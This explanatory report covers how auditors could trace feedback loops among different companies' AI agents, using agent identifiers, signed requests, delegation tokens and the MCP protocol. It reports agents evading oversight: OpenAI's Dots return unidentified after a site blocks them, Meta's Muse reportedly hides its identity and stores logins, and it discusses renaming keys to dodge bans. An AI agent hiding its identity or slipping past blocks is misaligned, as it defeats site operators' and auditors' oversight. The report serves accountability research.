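# Infrastructure for observing interactions between AI agents across providers

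## What an auditor must see to trace a loop between agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as calling a tool, placing an order or messaging another agent. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. An agent's provider is the organisation that runs it and serves it to users, whether or not that organisation built the underlying model. Agents act largely through services, which are websites, tools and programming interfaces, often run by other organisations. An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of its task.

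When agents from different providers interact, one agent's output becomes another's input. Sometimes an agent's output passes through other agents and later returns to it as input, creating a feedback loop. The loop can dampen a disturbance or amplify it, possibly without any single company seeing all of it. Researchers and engineers have proposed identifiers, protocols, linked logs, tamper-evident records, live monitoring and pooled data to make such loops visible. All of these serve an auditor, meaning anyone entitled to reconstruct what agents did, whether a regulator, an independent examiner, a researcher or an affected company.

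Direct dealings between companies' agents are still uncommon. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department that draws on consultations with a selection of firms, most companies as of mid-2026 use agents internally or put narrow ones in front of customers. Across company lines, often only one side has an agent. For example, the vendor Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers who are still represented by humans. Payments have moved further. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the merchant recognise that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides of a supply negotiation as a near-term extension of what already works. They also warn that a company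 may not realise it is dealing with an agent, because a supplier can use one in an exchange that the company designed for humans.

### A loop through three companies

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs agent A, which orders crates of a product. A supplier runs agent B, which fills the orders and reports how far stock has fallen below target. A forecaster runs agent C, which reads the stock reports and sells predictions of shortage. When C predicts a shortage, A orders more and B's stock falls. B reports the drop, C predicts a worse shortage, and A reads that prediction and orders more again.

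Nothing here is foolish. A buyer who expects a shortage should stock up, a supplier should report its stock truthfully, and falling stock really is a sign of scarcity. Suppose each agent passes on a signal only 6.3% stronger than the one it received. Over a full round the three responses multiply:

1.063 × 1.063 × 1.063 ≈ 1.20

So A's order grows by 20% a round. Starting from 100 crates, A orders 120, then 144, and after ten rounds 100 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 619, while shoppers buy the same amount as before. If the three responses multiplied to less than 1, the orders would shrink each round. This calculation leaves out things that might stop a real loop, such as a budget, a full warehouse or a buyer who checks the orders.

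This pattern closely resembles the bullwhip effect, long known in logistics, in which small changes in customer demand become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested whether language-model agents produce it too. They used the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order from the next. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. The agents' orders varied across repeated runs even when demand was identical, and the variation grew both towards the factory and from week to week. One classic cause of the bullwhip effect is rationing behaviour, where buyers who expect scarcity order more than they need, as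 Agent A does. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that teams of identical language-model agents amplify orders up the chain, though with much less variance than humans.

Runaway orders are not inevitable, however. In the tests by Long and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's total costs by 70%. Their best configuration combined a small reasoning model with shared data and limits on what agents could order, and its costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams. Sharing information also reduced the variance of orders in all four configurations in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. But whoever runs a Beer Game has every player's records, while the retailer, the supplier and the forecaster each have only their own.

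| Company | What its own records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | C's forecasts as A received them; A's orders to B | B's stock reports to C |
| Supplier | A's orders; B's stock reports to C | C's forecasts to A |
| Forecaster | B's stock reports as C read them; C's forecasts to A | A's orders to B |

An interaction graph shows agents and services as points and each recorded influence of one on another as an arrow. The loop has three arrows, but each company has a record of only two. It lacks the arrow between the other two companies, so it can draw only a line. The supplier sees a customer whose orders keep growing, while the retailer sees a forecaster whose warnings keep getting worse.

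According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a provider (the paper says "deployer") can in principle see everything that enters and leaves its agent, while the operator of a service sees only the activity that involves that service. The provider may choose not to keep what it sees, out of respect for users' privacy.

Together, any two of the three companies have records of all three arrows, provided they kept good logs. But nobody has combined those records, and doing so takes more than copying the files into one folder.

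### From three sets of files to one loop

The auditor has six things to establish:

1. who acted;
2. who influenced whom;
3. a key that joins the companies' records;
4. the order of events in time;
5. evidence that one event caused the next;
6. coverage, the share of agents, services or interactions for which a usable record exists.

"The retailer's agent" may be too vague an answer to who acted, because the retailer might run forty copies of A, one per region, each with its own memory and tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls each running copy an agent instance, and points out that instances of the same model can behave differently and may warrant different treatment. A person should be accountable for each instance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace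 agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The sample may not be representative, but the figure gives little reason for confidence that organisations could trace anyone else's agents.

To draw an arrow, the auditor needs more than proof that a message arrived. C's forecast reaches A along with weather data and last week's sales, and A may use any of them or none. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that current traces record what each step of an agent's run did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. They also distinguish an action that appears in a log from one that an auditor can reconstruct. If the log shows that A called the forecasting service at nine o'clock but omits the forecast it got back, the auditor can't reconstruct the action. One agent can also influence another without sending a message. Reid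 and colleagues treat a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write.

Joining the records is partly clerical work. The retailer files an order under its purchase number and the supplier files the same order under a sales number, so someone has to match them. The stock report is harder to match because it carries no order number. It sums up hundreds of orders from many customers, so A's contribution no longer appears separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists both difficulties among the ways auditing many agents differs from auditing one application: events are in different formats and trust zones, and intermediate agents may discard or summarise the context that the auditor needs.

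An auditor needs to know the timing of messages because a graph drawn from a month of records can show a loop that no information ever travelled around. Suppose A's order reaches B at 8:00, C's forecast reaches A at 9:00, and B's stock report reaches C at 10:00. The graph would contain all three links, but A sent the order before it had the forecast, and C sent the forecast before it had the report. In a feedback loop, A's order comes first, followed by a stock report that reflects the order, a forecast that reflects the report, and then A's next order. Establishing this sequence requires clocks that agree across companies, to within minutes if a round lasts a day and far more closely if it lasts a second. The logs must also still exist when the auditor asks for them.

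Even a spiral with the right timestamps may be a coincidence. A heatwave could raise orders, empty the supplier's shelves and worsen the forecasts without any agent affecting another. The auditor needs to know how much A would have ordered if C's forecast had been milder. Long and colleagues could approach that kind of question because they held customer demand fixed and reran the game, so the remaining variation came from the agents' own decisions. An auditor cannot rerun a real market, so the next best option is to replay A with an altered forecast, and to do so many times because a language model can respond differently to identical input. That requires A's exact inputs and configuration, which only the retailer has. A's written reasoning is also evidence, but Reid and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always match the strategy the model acts on.

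An auditor may find the causes of a harm without finding a single party to blame. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. In the three-company case, the auditor can attribute the 619 crates to A, B and C together, but not to any one of them.

The remaining problem is that the record may be incomplete. If the auditor finds no arrow from B to C, either B did not influence C or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues leave a version of this problem open even for a single system, because their measure of how much of a run the record covers cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged. The problem is worse between companies because nobody has a full list of the agents that the record should cover. For example, a fourth company's agent may also be buying on C's forecasts,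 in which case A explains only part of the falling stock.

Nian and colleagues list five conditions for a defensible audit. An auditor must be able to recover the actions, see which run they belonged to, check them against a policy, trace responsibility and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. These conditions overlap heavily with the six items, but their audit determines whether an action broke a policy, and the loop can occur without any action breaking one. Trust in the evidence applies to all six items, since a forged record can make any of them unreliable. They also show that if a record format omits a field that a rule depends on, the auditor cannot check the rule, however many events the log contains. Similarly, if no company's log has a field for where an input came from, logging more events will not reveal the loop.

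### Why testing each agent alone does not help

Suppose all three companies test their agents carefully before using them. The forecaster tests C on old stock reports, and its predictions score well. C may score even better in use, because A's extra orders help cause the shortages that C predicts. The retailer finds that A responds to a warning slightly more strongly than it might, by 6.3%, and sees no reason to object. None of the companies finds the factor of 1.20 in its own results. Someone could get it by multiplying the three test results, but only after learning that the agents form a ring, which depends on which agent reads which other agent's output once they are in use.

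Chan and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that tests before deployment miss what users and providers do later, such as fine-tuning the system, connecting it to new tools and giving different instances different instructions. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) adds that assessing AI as a single entity can overlook interactions and unanticipated feedback between agents with different functions. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that each pass their own evaluation do not necessarily form a safe system together, and that someone should test the whole system over many rounds. A company cannot do this alone if it cannot see how its counterparts' agents work. It can build stand-ins for them, but the result then depends on how well it guessed. Joint tests would help to prevent loops, but they would not supply the auditor's six items, which concern particular events on particular days.

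### Visibility and agent infrastructure

The current debate about what to record goes back largely to *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues. The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and it assesses three kinds of measure. An agent identifier marks an agent's outputs or requests to show that an agent is involved and, in stronger forms, which one. An activity log stores selected inputs, outputs and actions. Real-time monitoring automatically inspects an agent's activity as it happens and can flag or stop it.

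Identifiers help establish who acted, and logs hold the raw material for tracing influence and timing. Monitoring does not require anyone to store data, which Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper counts as an advantage for customers who worry about confidentiality. A monitor could therefore stop an absurd order and leave an auditor with no record to read. The paper lists destabilising feedback loops among its reasons for studying groups of agents, citing the 2010 flash crash as a precedent, and suggests combining several logs to model how a malfunction spreads. But each measure starts with one provider or service and its own traffic, so an auditor needs cooperation from others to get a key that links the records and to cover the whole loop.

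*Infrastructure for AI Agents* took up that side of the problem a year later. By agent infrastructure Chan and colleagues mean technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with their surroundings. Their analogy is road traffic, where driver training changes the driver and traffic lights change the road. They give this infrastructure three functions:

| Function | Proposals |
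|---|---|
| Attribution: linking actions and properties to agents, users or others | Binding an agent to a legal identity; certifying its properties; agent IDs |
| Interaction: shaping how agents deal with others | Separate channels for agent traffic; layers through which people can intervene; communication protocols; devices that enforce commitments |
| Response: dealing with harmful actions | Incident reporting; rollbacks that undo an action |

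The proposals differ in how much they depend on adoption by others. Chan and colleagues note that layers for human intervention and rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, but an agent ID is useful only if others can recognise it, and a communication protocol only if both parties can use it. They expect adoption to be harder between organisations than within one. This makes auditing harder because the tools a company has most reason to install by itself help least in tracing a loop through other companies.

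### Who can require the records

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all of them. If A, B and C belonged to three departments of one firm, management could require a common log format. Finding the loop would still take work, but it would not require anyone's permission.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules that they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. The retailer, the supplier and the forecaster could agree on common agent identities and a shared log in which each company signs its own entries, much as Reid and colleagues suggest. All three would have to see the need beforehand and join. If the supplier and the forecaster each had a contract only with the retailer, they would have no duty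 to each other, and the missing arrow runs between those two companies.

In open environments, nobody governs the whole loop. C might collect its stock figures from the supplier's public web page, with no contract and without the supplier knowing that an agent reads them. The retailer can still log what A does and refuse to deal with agents it cannot identify, but it cannot make strangers keep records. Reid and colleagues describe coverage in this setting as incomplete by construction. Because they classify a system by its weakest common governance, C's reading of that page would put the whole loop in the open setting, even if a contract covered the other two arrows.

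## Agent identifiers: naming an agent and proving the name

A company that deals with agents run by strangers can refuse those it cannot identify if it has a way to identify the rest. An agent identifier gives the company a name to check. Anyone can claim a name, so most of the engineering goes into proving that the name belongs to the agent using it. Many of the disputes in 2026 have been about who must identify themselves to whom.

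An agent's name establishes who acted. When the same name appears in two companies' logs, the auditor of the three-company loop can also use it to join the records.

### What carries the name, who reads it and what it refers to

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes three decisions in designing an identifier. One is which outputs carry it. An image can carry a watermark, while a request to a service can carry a header, a labelled line of text sent before the content. A provider might label only important outputs, such as purchases, or only those above a certain size. A size threshold would work badly for the auditor. If the retailer labelled only orders of 500 crates or more, the first label would appear on A's tenth order, for 516 crates, after the loop had run for nine rounds.

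Another decision is who can read the identifier. When an agent makes a payment, the bank, the other party, or both might see the name. Chan and colleagues add that other agents may also need to see it for anyone to spot risks that arise between agents. In the loop, B can read A's name on an order, but B's stock report gives only a total, so C sees none of the names.

The remaining decision is how specific the name should be. With the vaguest name, the supplier knows only that some agent placed the order. A product name would identify the retailer's ordering agent, and an instance name would identify the copy of A that buys for the northern region. A sub-agent name would identify a helper that this copy started in the morning to compare freight prices. The product name is enough to send a complaint, but explaining the orders requires the instance name, because A runs as forty regional copies.

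It isn't obvious where one instance ends and the next begins. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly one chat session, meaning one user plus one context window, the text available to the model. Even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. By that definition, a copy of A that starts each day with an empty context is a new instance each day, so the auditor needs something that links Tuesday's instance to Monday's.

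An ID in their sense holds an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are facts about the instance. The attributes can include past incidents, test results, the instructions the instance runs under, and which other instances it created or which one created it. *Visibility into AI Agents* calls a similar bundle an agent card and adds the people and companies behind the agent. A regulator who received a complaint about a scam could match the identifier on the transaction to the card, then ask the provider to investigate the agent or shut it down. (The A2A protocol uses "Agent Card" for something else, a document in which an agent advertises what it can do.)

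Not every reader needs every attribute. A government might see the user's legal name while a supplier sees only that the agent passed a security test. Many attributes narrow down the group an agent belongs to without identifying the agent itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls these partial identifiers. To identify an agent uniquely, the paper prefers decentralised identifiers, which software generates cryptographically without a central registry to issue them.

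### From a typed name to a signed mandate

*IDs for AI Systems* lists three attacks that an identifier must withstand. Someone can alter it in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted source, or copy a genuine one onto their own agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against the first. The forms of identifier in use differ mostly in how they handle the other two, and A's order to the supplier is a convenient test of each form.

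The weakest form of identifier is a header in which A states its name. Chan and colleagues point out that anyone who knows what to type can forge it. An agent that prefers anonymity can also omit it or claim to be an ordinary browser. The header is still somewhat useful because most senders have no reason to impersonate the retailer's ordering agent, but it can't prove who placed an order if somebody denies having placed it.

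A signed web request lets the receiver use a key to check the sender's name. The retailer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one on its own website. Under HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the sender lists which parts of the request it is signing, signs them with the private key and sends the list and signature as headers. The supplier fetches the public key and checks the signature, which shows that the request came from someone who holds the matching private key. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that the internet company Cloudflare promotes, applies this to bots and agents and adds a header with the key's location. A forger would need the private key, or enough control over the retailer's website to publish a different public key.

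A signature authenticates only the parts of a request that the sender signed. A signature over the supplier's host name and the time shows that the retailer's agent contacted the supplier at that moment. It doesn't show that the order was for 120 crates, because that number is in the body of the request. To cover the number, the sender must also sign a digest of the body, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the body does. An auditor who reads "signature valid" in the supplier's log should check which parts the sender signed.

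The next form of identifier names the running software, which cloud computing calls a workload. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload a credential. When a process requests an identity, an issuer inside the company checks which machine it is on and what that machine reports about it, such as the program it came from. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered, the issuer provides a short-lived certificate that names the workload and often expires within about an hour. This avoids long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to call services. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such keys being left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

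A forger would have to steal the certificate's private key and use it before the certificate expired, or get another program past the issuer's checks, which generally requires control of the machine or the issuer. The supplier learns which of the retailer's workloads placed the order, but only if it has agreed to trust the retailer's issuer. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group, is developing ways to carry such identities across systems. Even a secure certificate doesn't distinguish between agents running in the same process, so if all forty copies of A run in one process, they share one name.

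None of these forms tells the supplier for whom A is acting. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, can. The retailer's buyer logs in, and A presents proof of the buyer's login together with its own credential to an authorisation server. The server returns a token, a short signed statement, which might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "buyer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-A-north" },
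  "scope": "place-orders"
}
```

Here "sub" names the subject, the person whose authority A is using, and "act" names the actor. The supplier learns from the token who authorised the order, which agent placed it and what the agent had permission to do. A forger needs the server's signing key to create a false token. Stealing a real one is easier, because an ordinary token works for whoever holds it. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a key held by the agent, so a thief has to steal both.

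If A hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the server can nest the "act" fields, with the sub-agent as the current actor and A inside it as the earlier one. The token then contains a delegation chain, an ordered record of who gave authority to whom. But under the standard that defines "act", the receiver must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, so a service has little reason to check them. Each further delegation also needs an authorisation server that the next party trusts. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns companies that rely on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

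### What these names would record of the loop

Most identification schemes name whoever makes a request. Suppose A sends its orders to B, C fetches B's stock reports, and A fetches C's forecasts.

| Influence | Who makes the request | Agent named in the request |
|---|---|---|
| A's order affects B | A | A |
| B's stock report affects C | C | C |
| C's forecast affects A | A | A |

In the second and third rows the influence travels in the reply, so the name belongs to the agent that was influenced. B never calls anyone, so no log contains an agent identifier for B. The forecaster can tell only that the stock report came from the supplier's website. The site's HTTPS certificate confirms the domain, but an agent, a database or a clerk could have produced the figures. HTTP Message Signatures can cover replies, and two workloads can show each other their certificates, so remedies exist. But the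 companies would have to choose to adopt them, and a website that is trying to keep out bad visitors has no particular need to label its own answers.

Delegation tokens don't reveal the loop either, but for a different reason. The buyer authorises A to order, a manager at the supplier authorises B to report, and someone at the forecaster authorises C to sell predictions. These are three separate chains of delegation, each starting inside one company. A influences B and B influences C, but no authority passes between them. The auditor therefore wouldn't find a loop in the three companies' delegation records, even if those records were flawless.

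### Signing, blocking and keeping quiet

Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so it is well placed to observe automated visitors and has a commercial interest in sorting them. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports Cloudflare data from June in which bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages. Many of these bots are not agents, but Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

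Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are both built on the signing scheme Web Bot Auth, according to Observer. Cloudflare also keeps a directory of known bots and agents, which had more than 800 entries by November 2026 and was receiving around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026). To earn verified status, an agent must identify itself securely, behave as it claims to and commit no abuse.

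Consumers' own agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time, according to the security company Arkose Labs in Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026). Arkose sells software for detecting agents that don't identify themselves, so it benefits from a low number, and such agents are hard to count. Even if the true share were several times higher, a rule that applies only to agents that identify themselves would miss most consumer agents.

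Some agents don't identify themselves partly because of incentives. Akamai, which also filters traffic for websites, lists Meta's Muse among the agents that work silently. In *Os agentes silenciosos já estão no seu site*, Maynard writes for Akamai that OpenAI's Dots sign their requests when they run in OpenAI's cloud but not when they run on the customer's own computer. OpenAI tells customers that if a site blocks the cloud browser, they can ask their Dot to try the connected computer. An agent that a site has blocked can therefore return without identifying itself.

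By Maynard's account, Amazon removed Meta's Muse from its store on 20 September 2026 after Meta refused to leave Amazon out. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps that week. A bank has good reason to want to know whether a customer or a program is moving money, but a shop may want agents to identify themselves for other reasons. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without ever seeing an advertisement challenges some business models. The provider of such an agent can reasonably worry that identifying it will get it blocked.

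On 5 November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID proof-of-human credential, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation. The proposal, introduced in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), aims to let a site act against one abusive user without blocking everybody who uses the same agent. In Cloudflare's example of the problem, as Biometric Update retells it, an assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords, its only option is to ban Ezra, so the other three lose access too. A site would choose among the proposal's four tiers according to the risk.

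| Tier | What the site can recognise | What an auditor could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent, but none of its users | The agent's traffic as a whole |
| Session | One agent instance during one session | A single visit |
| Account | The same user across sessions | A user's dealings over time |
| Unique | The same person everywhere | A person across many services |

Sites would report abusive users, and the agent's operator would have to act on the reports, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare intends to require evidence of such controls for verified status. Parts of this are already usable. For example, a site can apply a firewall rule to a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account behind a shared agent. The rest is planned but has no dates, and Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that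 the coalition has not named its members. Both sponsors also stand to gain, since Cloudflare runs the directory and World ID is one of the credentials that would satisfy the top tier.

The proposal would be of limited help to the auditor of the loop because it is designed to separate users who share an agent. A has one user, the retailer, and the auditor wants to tell apart forty copies of A. The session tier identifies a single instance, but only until the session ends.

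### NIST's attempt at common ground

Forkast (2026) reported that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) had warned that if each vendor builds a proprietary identity system, developers will have to connect to each one separately and handle its particular security model. An auditor would then have to match names across vendors as well as across companies.

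In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposing a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could work for agents. Many of NIST's questions to the public were basic, such as which facts an agent's identity must include, whether those facts should be fixed or change with the task, and how to tie an agent to the human who authorised it. The project would begin with agents inside an enterprise and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources" at first. It would therefore help the retailer name its forty copies of A before it helped the supplier decide whether to believe those names.

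The paper drew more than 600 responses. In its response, the password company 1Password argued that agent identity is several problems, including identifying, enrolling and authenticating an agent (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*). The OpenID Foundation (2026), answering a separate NIST request about agent security, described a gap between the fine-grained results people expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

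NIST followed up on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten tenets for both consumer and enterprise agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and revocable access and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The tenets are not binding. They will guide NIST's demonstrations and eventually a practice guide, which will also be voluntary.

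### Valid names that mislead

An identifier can pass every check and still lead the auditor to the wrong party. This probably happens most often when a person lends an agent their login. If the retailer's buyer gives A her password for the supplier's ordering site and A orders 619 crates, the supplier's log shows that the buyer ordered them. NIST describes people handing their logins to agents as a common pattern, and says that businesses may then struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a human. The buyer may not know about the order either, because someone who has handed over a credential may be unable to see what the agent does next, as the identity company Persona (2026) points out.

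When many instances share one credential, the supplier sees only their combined order, which hides the loop. Suppose each of the forty copies of A orders 100 crates, and only the northern one enters the loop. After ten rounds its order has grown to 619, but the retailer's combined order has risen only 13%, from 4,000 to 4,519, which a supplier would probably attribute to a good season. If each copy had its own name, the supplier would see that one order had grown sixfold while the other thirty-nine hadn't changed.

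Official and industry advice agrees on this point. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends that companies model each agent as a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a vendor's reading of guidance from the US National Security Agency, says developers should give every agent its own keys and reject any key that isn't in a trusted registry. The retailer can do all this on its own for the copies of A it knows about.

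A supplier dealing with agent A may not know about A's sub-agents. Chan and colleagues observed in *Visibility into AI Agents* that no method existed for determining when one agent has created another. If a sub-agent borrows A's credential, its actions are recorded as A's. If it gets a new credential with no link to A, it looks like a new customer, and the supplier may then mistake one buyer's demand for two. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes linking the sub-agent's ID to that of the agent that started it. Existing standards do not yet solve the problem. Flanagan reports that at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, people working on OAuth and WIMSE were still discussing how OAuth's client identifiers do not clearly distinguish a piece of software from a particular running instance of it. Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that NIST mentions, would carry the authorisation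 along a chain of calls, but only participating parties can add themselves to the chain.

New identities are easy to create because a key pair takes a fraction of a second to generate. A signature proves only that the same key is in use as before. Suppose that after the sixth order, for 249 crates, the retailer moves A to a new key without telling the supplier. To the supplier, it looks as if one customer left after ordering 249 crates and another arrived with a first order of 299. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because companies routinely replace keys for good reasons.

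Deliberate renaming is harder to stop. Trusted Agent Delegation is designed to give users a reason to keep an established name, by letting sites build trust in known users and watch for those who keep changing identity. Arkose claims that its identifier stays with an agent when the agent changes networks or is updated. Such a match would be inferred from behaviour and could be wrong, whereas a signature is either valid or not. Any scheme that distrusts new names also burdens honest newcomers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) suggests a milder approach, in which services might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in.

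### Following agents to the people behind them

One permanent name for each agent, readable everywhere, would serve the auditor best, but it is also the most worrying design for agents that act for private individuals. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services can match the agent's name across sites, they can piece together these details even though none of them needs them all. *Visibility into AI Agents* makes the more general point that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents amounts to information about the people.

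One reply is to give the agent a different name at each service. OpenID Connect, a login standard that builds on OAuth, already offers this for people. A simple version takes a secret key *k* that only the provider holds and a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse:

name shown to a service = *H*(*k*, agent, service)

The northern copy of A might then appear to the supplier as 7f3 and to the forecaster as c21. Each company can recognise the copy next time, and build up trust in it or ban it. If the two companies compare customer lists, the names don't match. This removes the easiest way to link the two records, though the companies could still link them by a payment card, a delivery address or the timing of requests.

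For the auditor, this brings back the original difficulty. The supplier's records show 7f3 ordering from B, and the forecaster's records show c21 buying forecasts from C. Put together, they give

7f3 → B → C → c21

which is a line. The supplier and the forecaster can still draw all three arrows between them, but they can no longer tell that the arrows form a ring. Only the retailer can show that both ends are A, and it may not want to, since doing so shows that its own agent helped to drive up the orders.

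If the retailer does hand over *k*, the auditor can recompute both names and check them against the logs. But the auditor can then also compute the names of every other agent that *k* covers, at every service. The retailer could limit this exposure by changing the key each month, keeping the old keys, and releasing only the key for the month in question. Alternatively, an independent body could hold the keys. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for access to records in general, with identifiable information available on request when there is a compelling need, possibly after a third-party adjudicator has approved.

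This works well enough for an investigation that starts from a known harm, such as a fraud. It works less well for a loop, because the auditor's best reason for asking to match the names is that A's orders come back to A as forecasts, and nobody can see that until the names have been matched. Treating personal and business agents differently would ease the problem. Matching the names used by a retailer's stock-buying software wouldn't reveal anyone's medical condition, although the retailer may have commercial reasons to keep its suppliers and forecasters from sharing what they know about it. A rule could require companies' agents to use stable names and allow private individuals' agents to use a new one at each service. Applying it would require a way to tell the two apart, which is harder when the same provider runs both or when a company's buyer places the order through a personal assistant.

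## Communication protocols: what their messages reveal

Suppose the auditor knows that agent A contacted the supplier's server at nine o'clock. The server's log shows that A posted 212 bytes to a page called "/v2/po" and that the server accepted them. An engineer at the supplier would recognise this as a purchase order, but the auditor might not. The forecaster's server has a different private layout, so the auditor would have to learn how each company's system works before mapping any interactions.

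A communication protocol fixes the layout in advance. If all three companies use the same protocol, and it has fields for the sender, the receiver, the task and the task's current state, one program can find each interaction in any company's records and extract those facts.

Two protocols matter most here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The MCP project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Neither figure shows how many companies have agents that interact with other companies' agents.

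In the three-company loop, assume that A's orders travel over A2A, while the requests for stock reports and forecasts use MCP.

### A forecast request in MCP

To get a forecast, A calls a tool on the forecaster's server. Under the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, the request looks like this, leaving out a long prefix on the names inside "_meta":

```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
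Mcp-Name: get_forecast

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": { "product": "P-12", "weeks": 2 },
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientInfo": { "name": "agent-A", "version": "3.1" },
      "clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies, in abridged form:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
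  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "structuredContent": { "shortfall_crates": 900 },
    "_meta": { "serverInfo": { "name": "agent-C", "version": "7" } }
  }
}
```

The method and the tool's name appear in both the headers and the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) explains that the header copies let a gateway, a server through which a company routes its traffic, sort requests without reading the body. The forecaster can also mark certain arguments for copying into headers. If it marked the product, a gateway could log only which product each forecast concerned.

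The "id" matches the reply to its request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires it to differ only from the ids of the sender's other unanswered requests. A may therefore reuse 41 once the reply arrives, so the id can't serve as a permanent reference number. A single forecast can also involve more than one id. If the server needs more information, it returns the result type "input_required", and A repeats the call under a new id with the answer attached.

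The "clientInfo" entry gives the name and version of A's software. It is optional, and the protocol doesn't verify it. All forty copies of A could send the same entry, and so could an impostor. The "serverInfo" entry has the same weaknesses, but it names the replying side, which most identification schemes in use don't do.

None of these fields gives the time, the person A is acting for, or what A did with the forecast. An access token sent with the message might name the person, and each company's log would normally add a time. A's use of the forecast would be visible only inside the retailer.

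Until July, servers could issue a session ID that the client sent with every later request, and an auditor could have used it to group related requests. According to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026), the new version removes the session ID so that any copy of a server can answer any request. That makes sense for a busy service, but a server that needs to connect several calls now has to issue its own handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. The auditor therefore has to find out what each server calls its handle.

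Old and new versions of the protocol will also coexist for some time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript SDK uses the older version unless a developer opts in to the new one.

### An order in A2A

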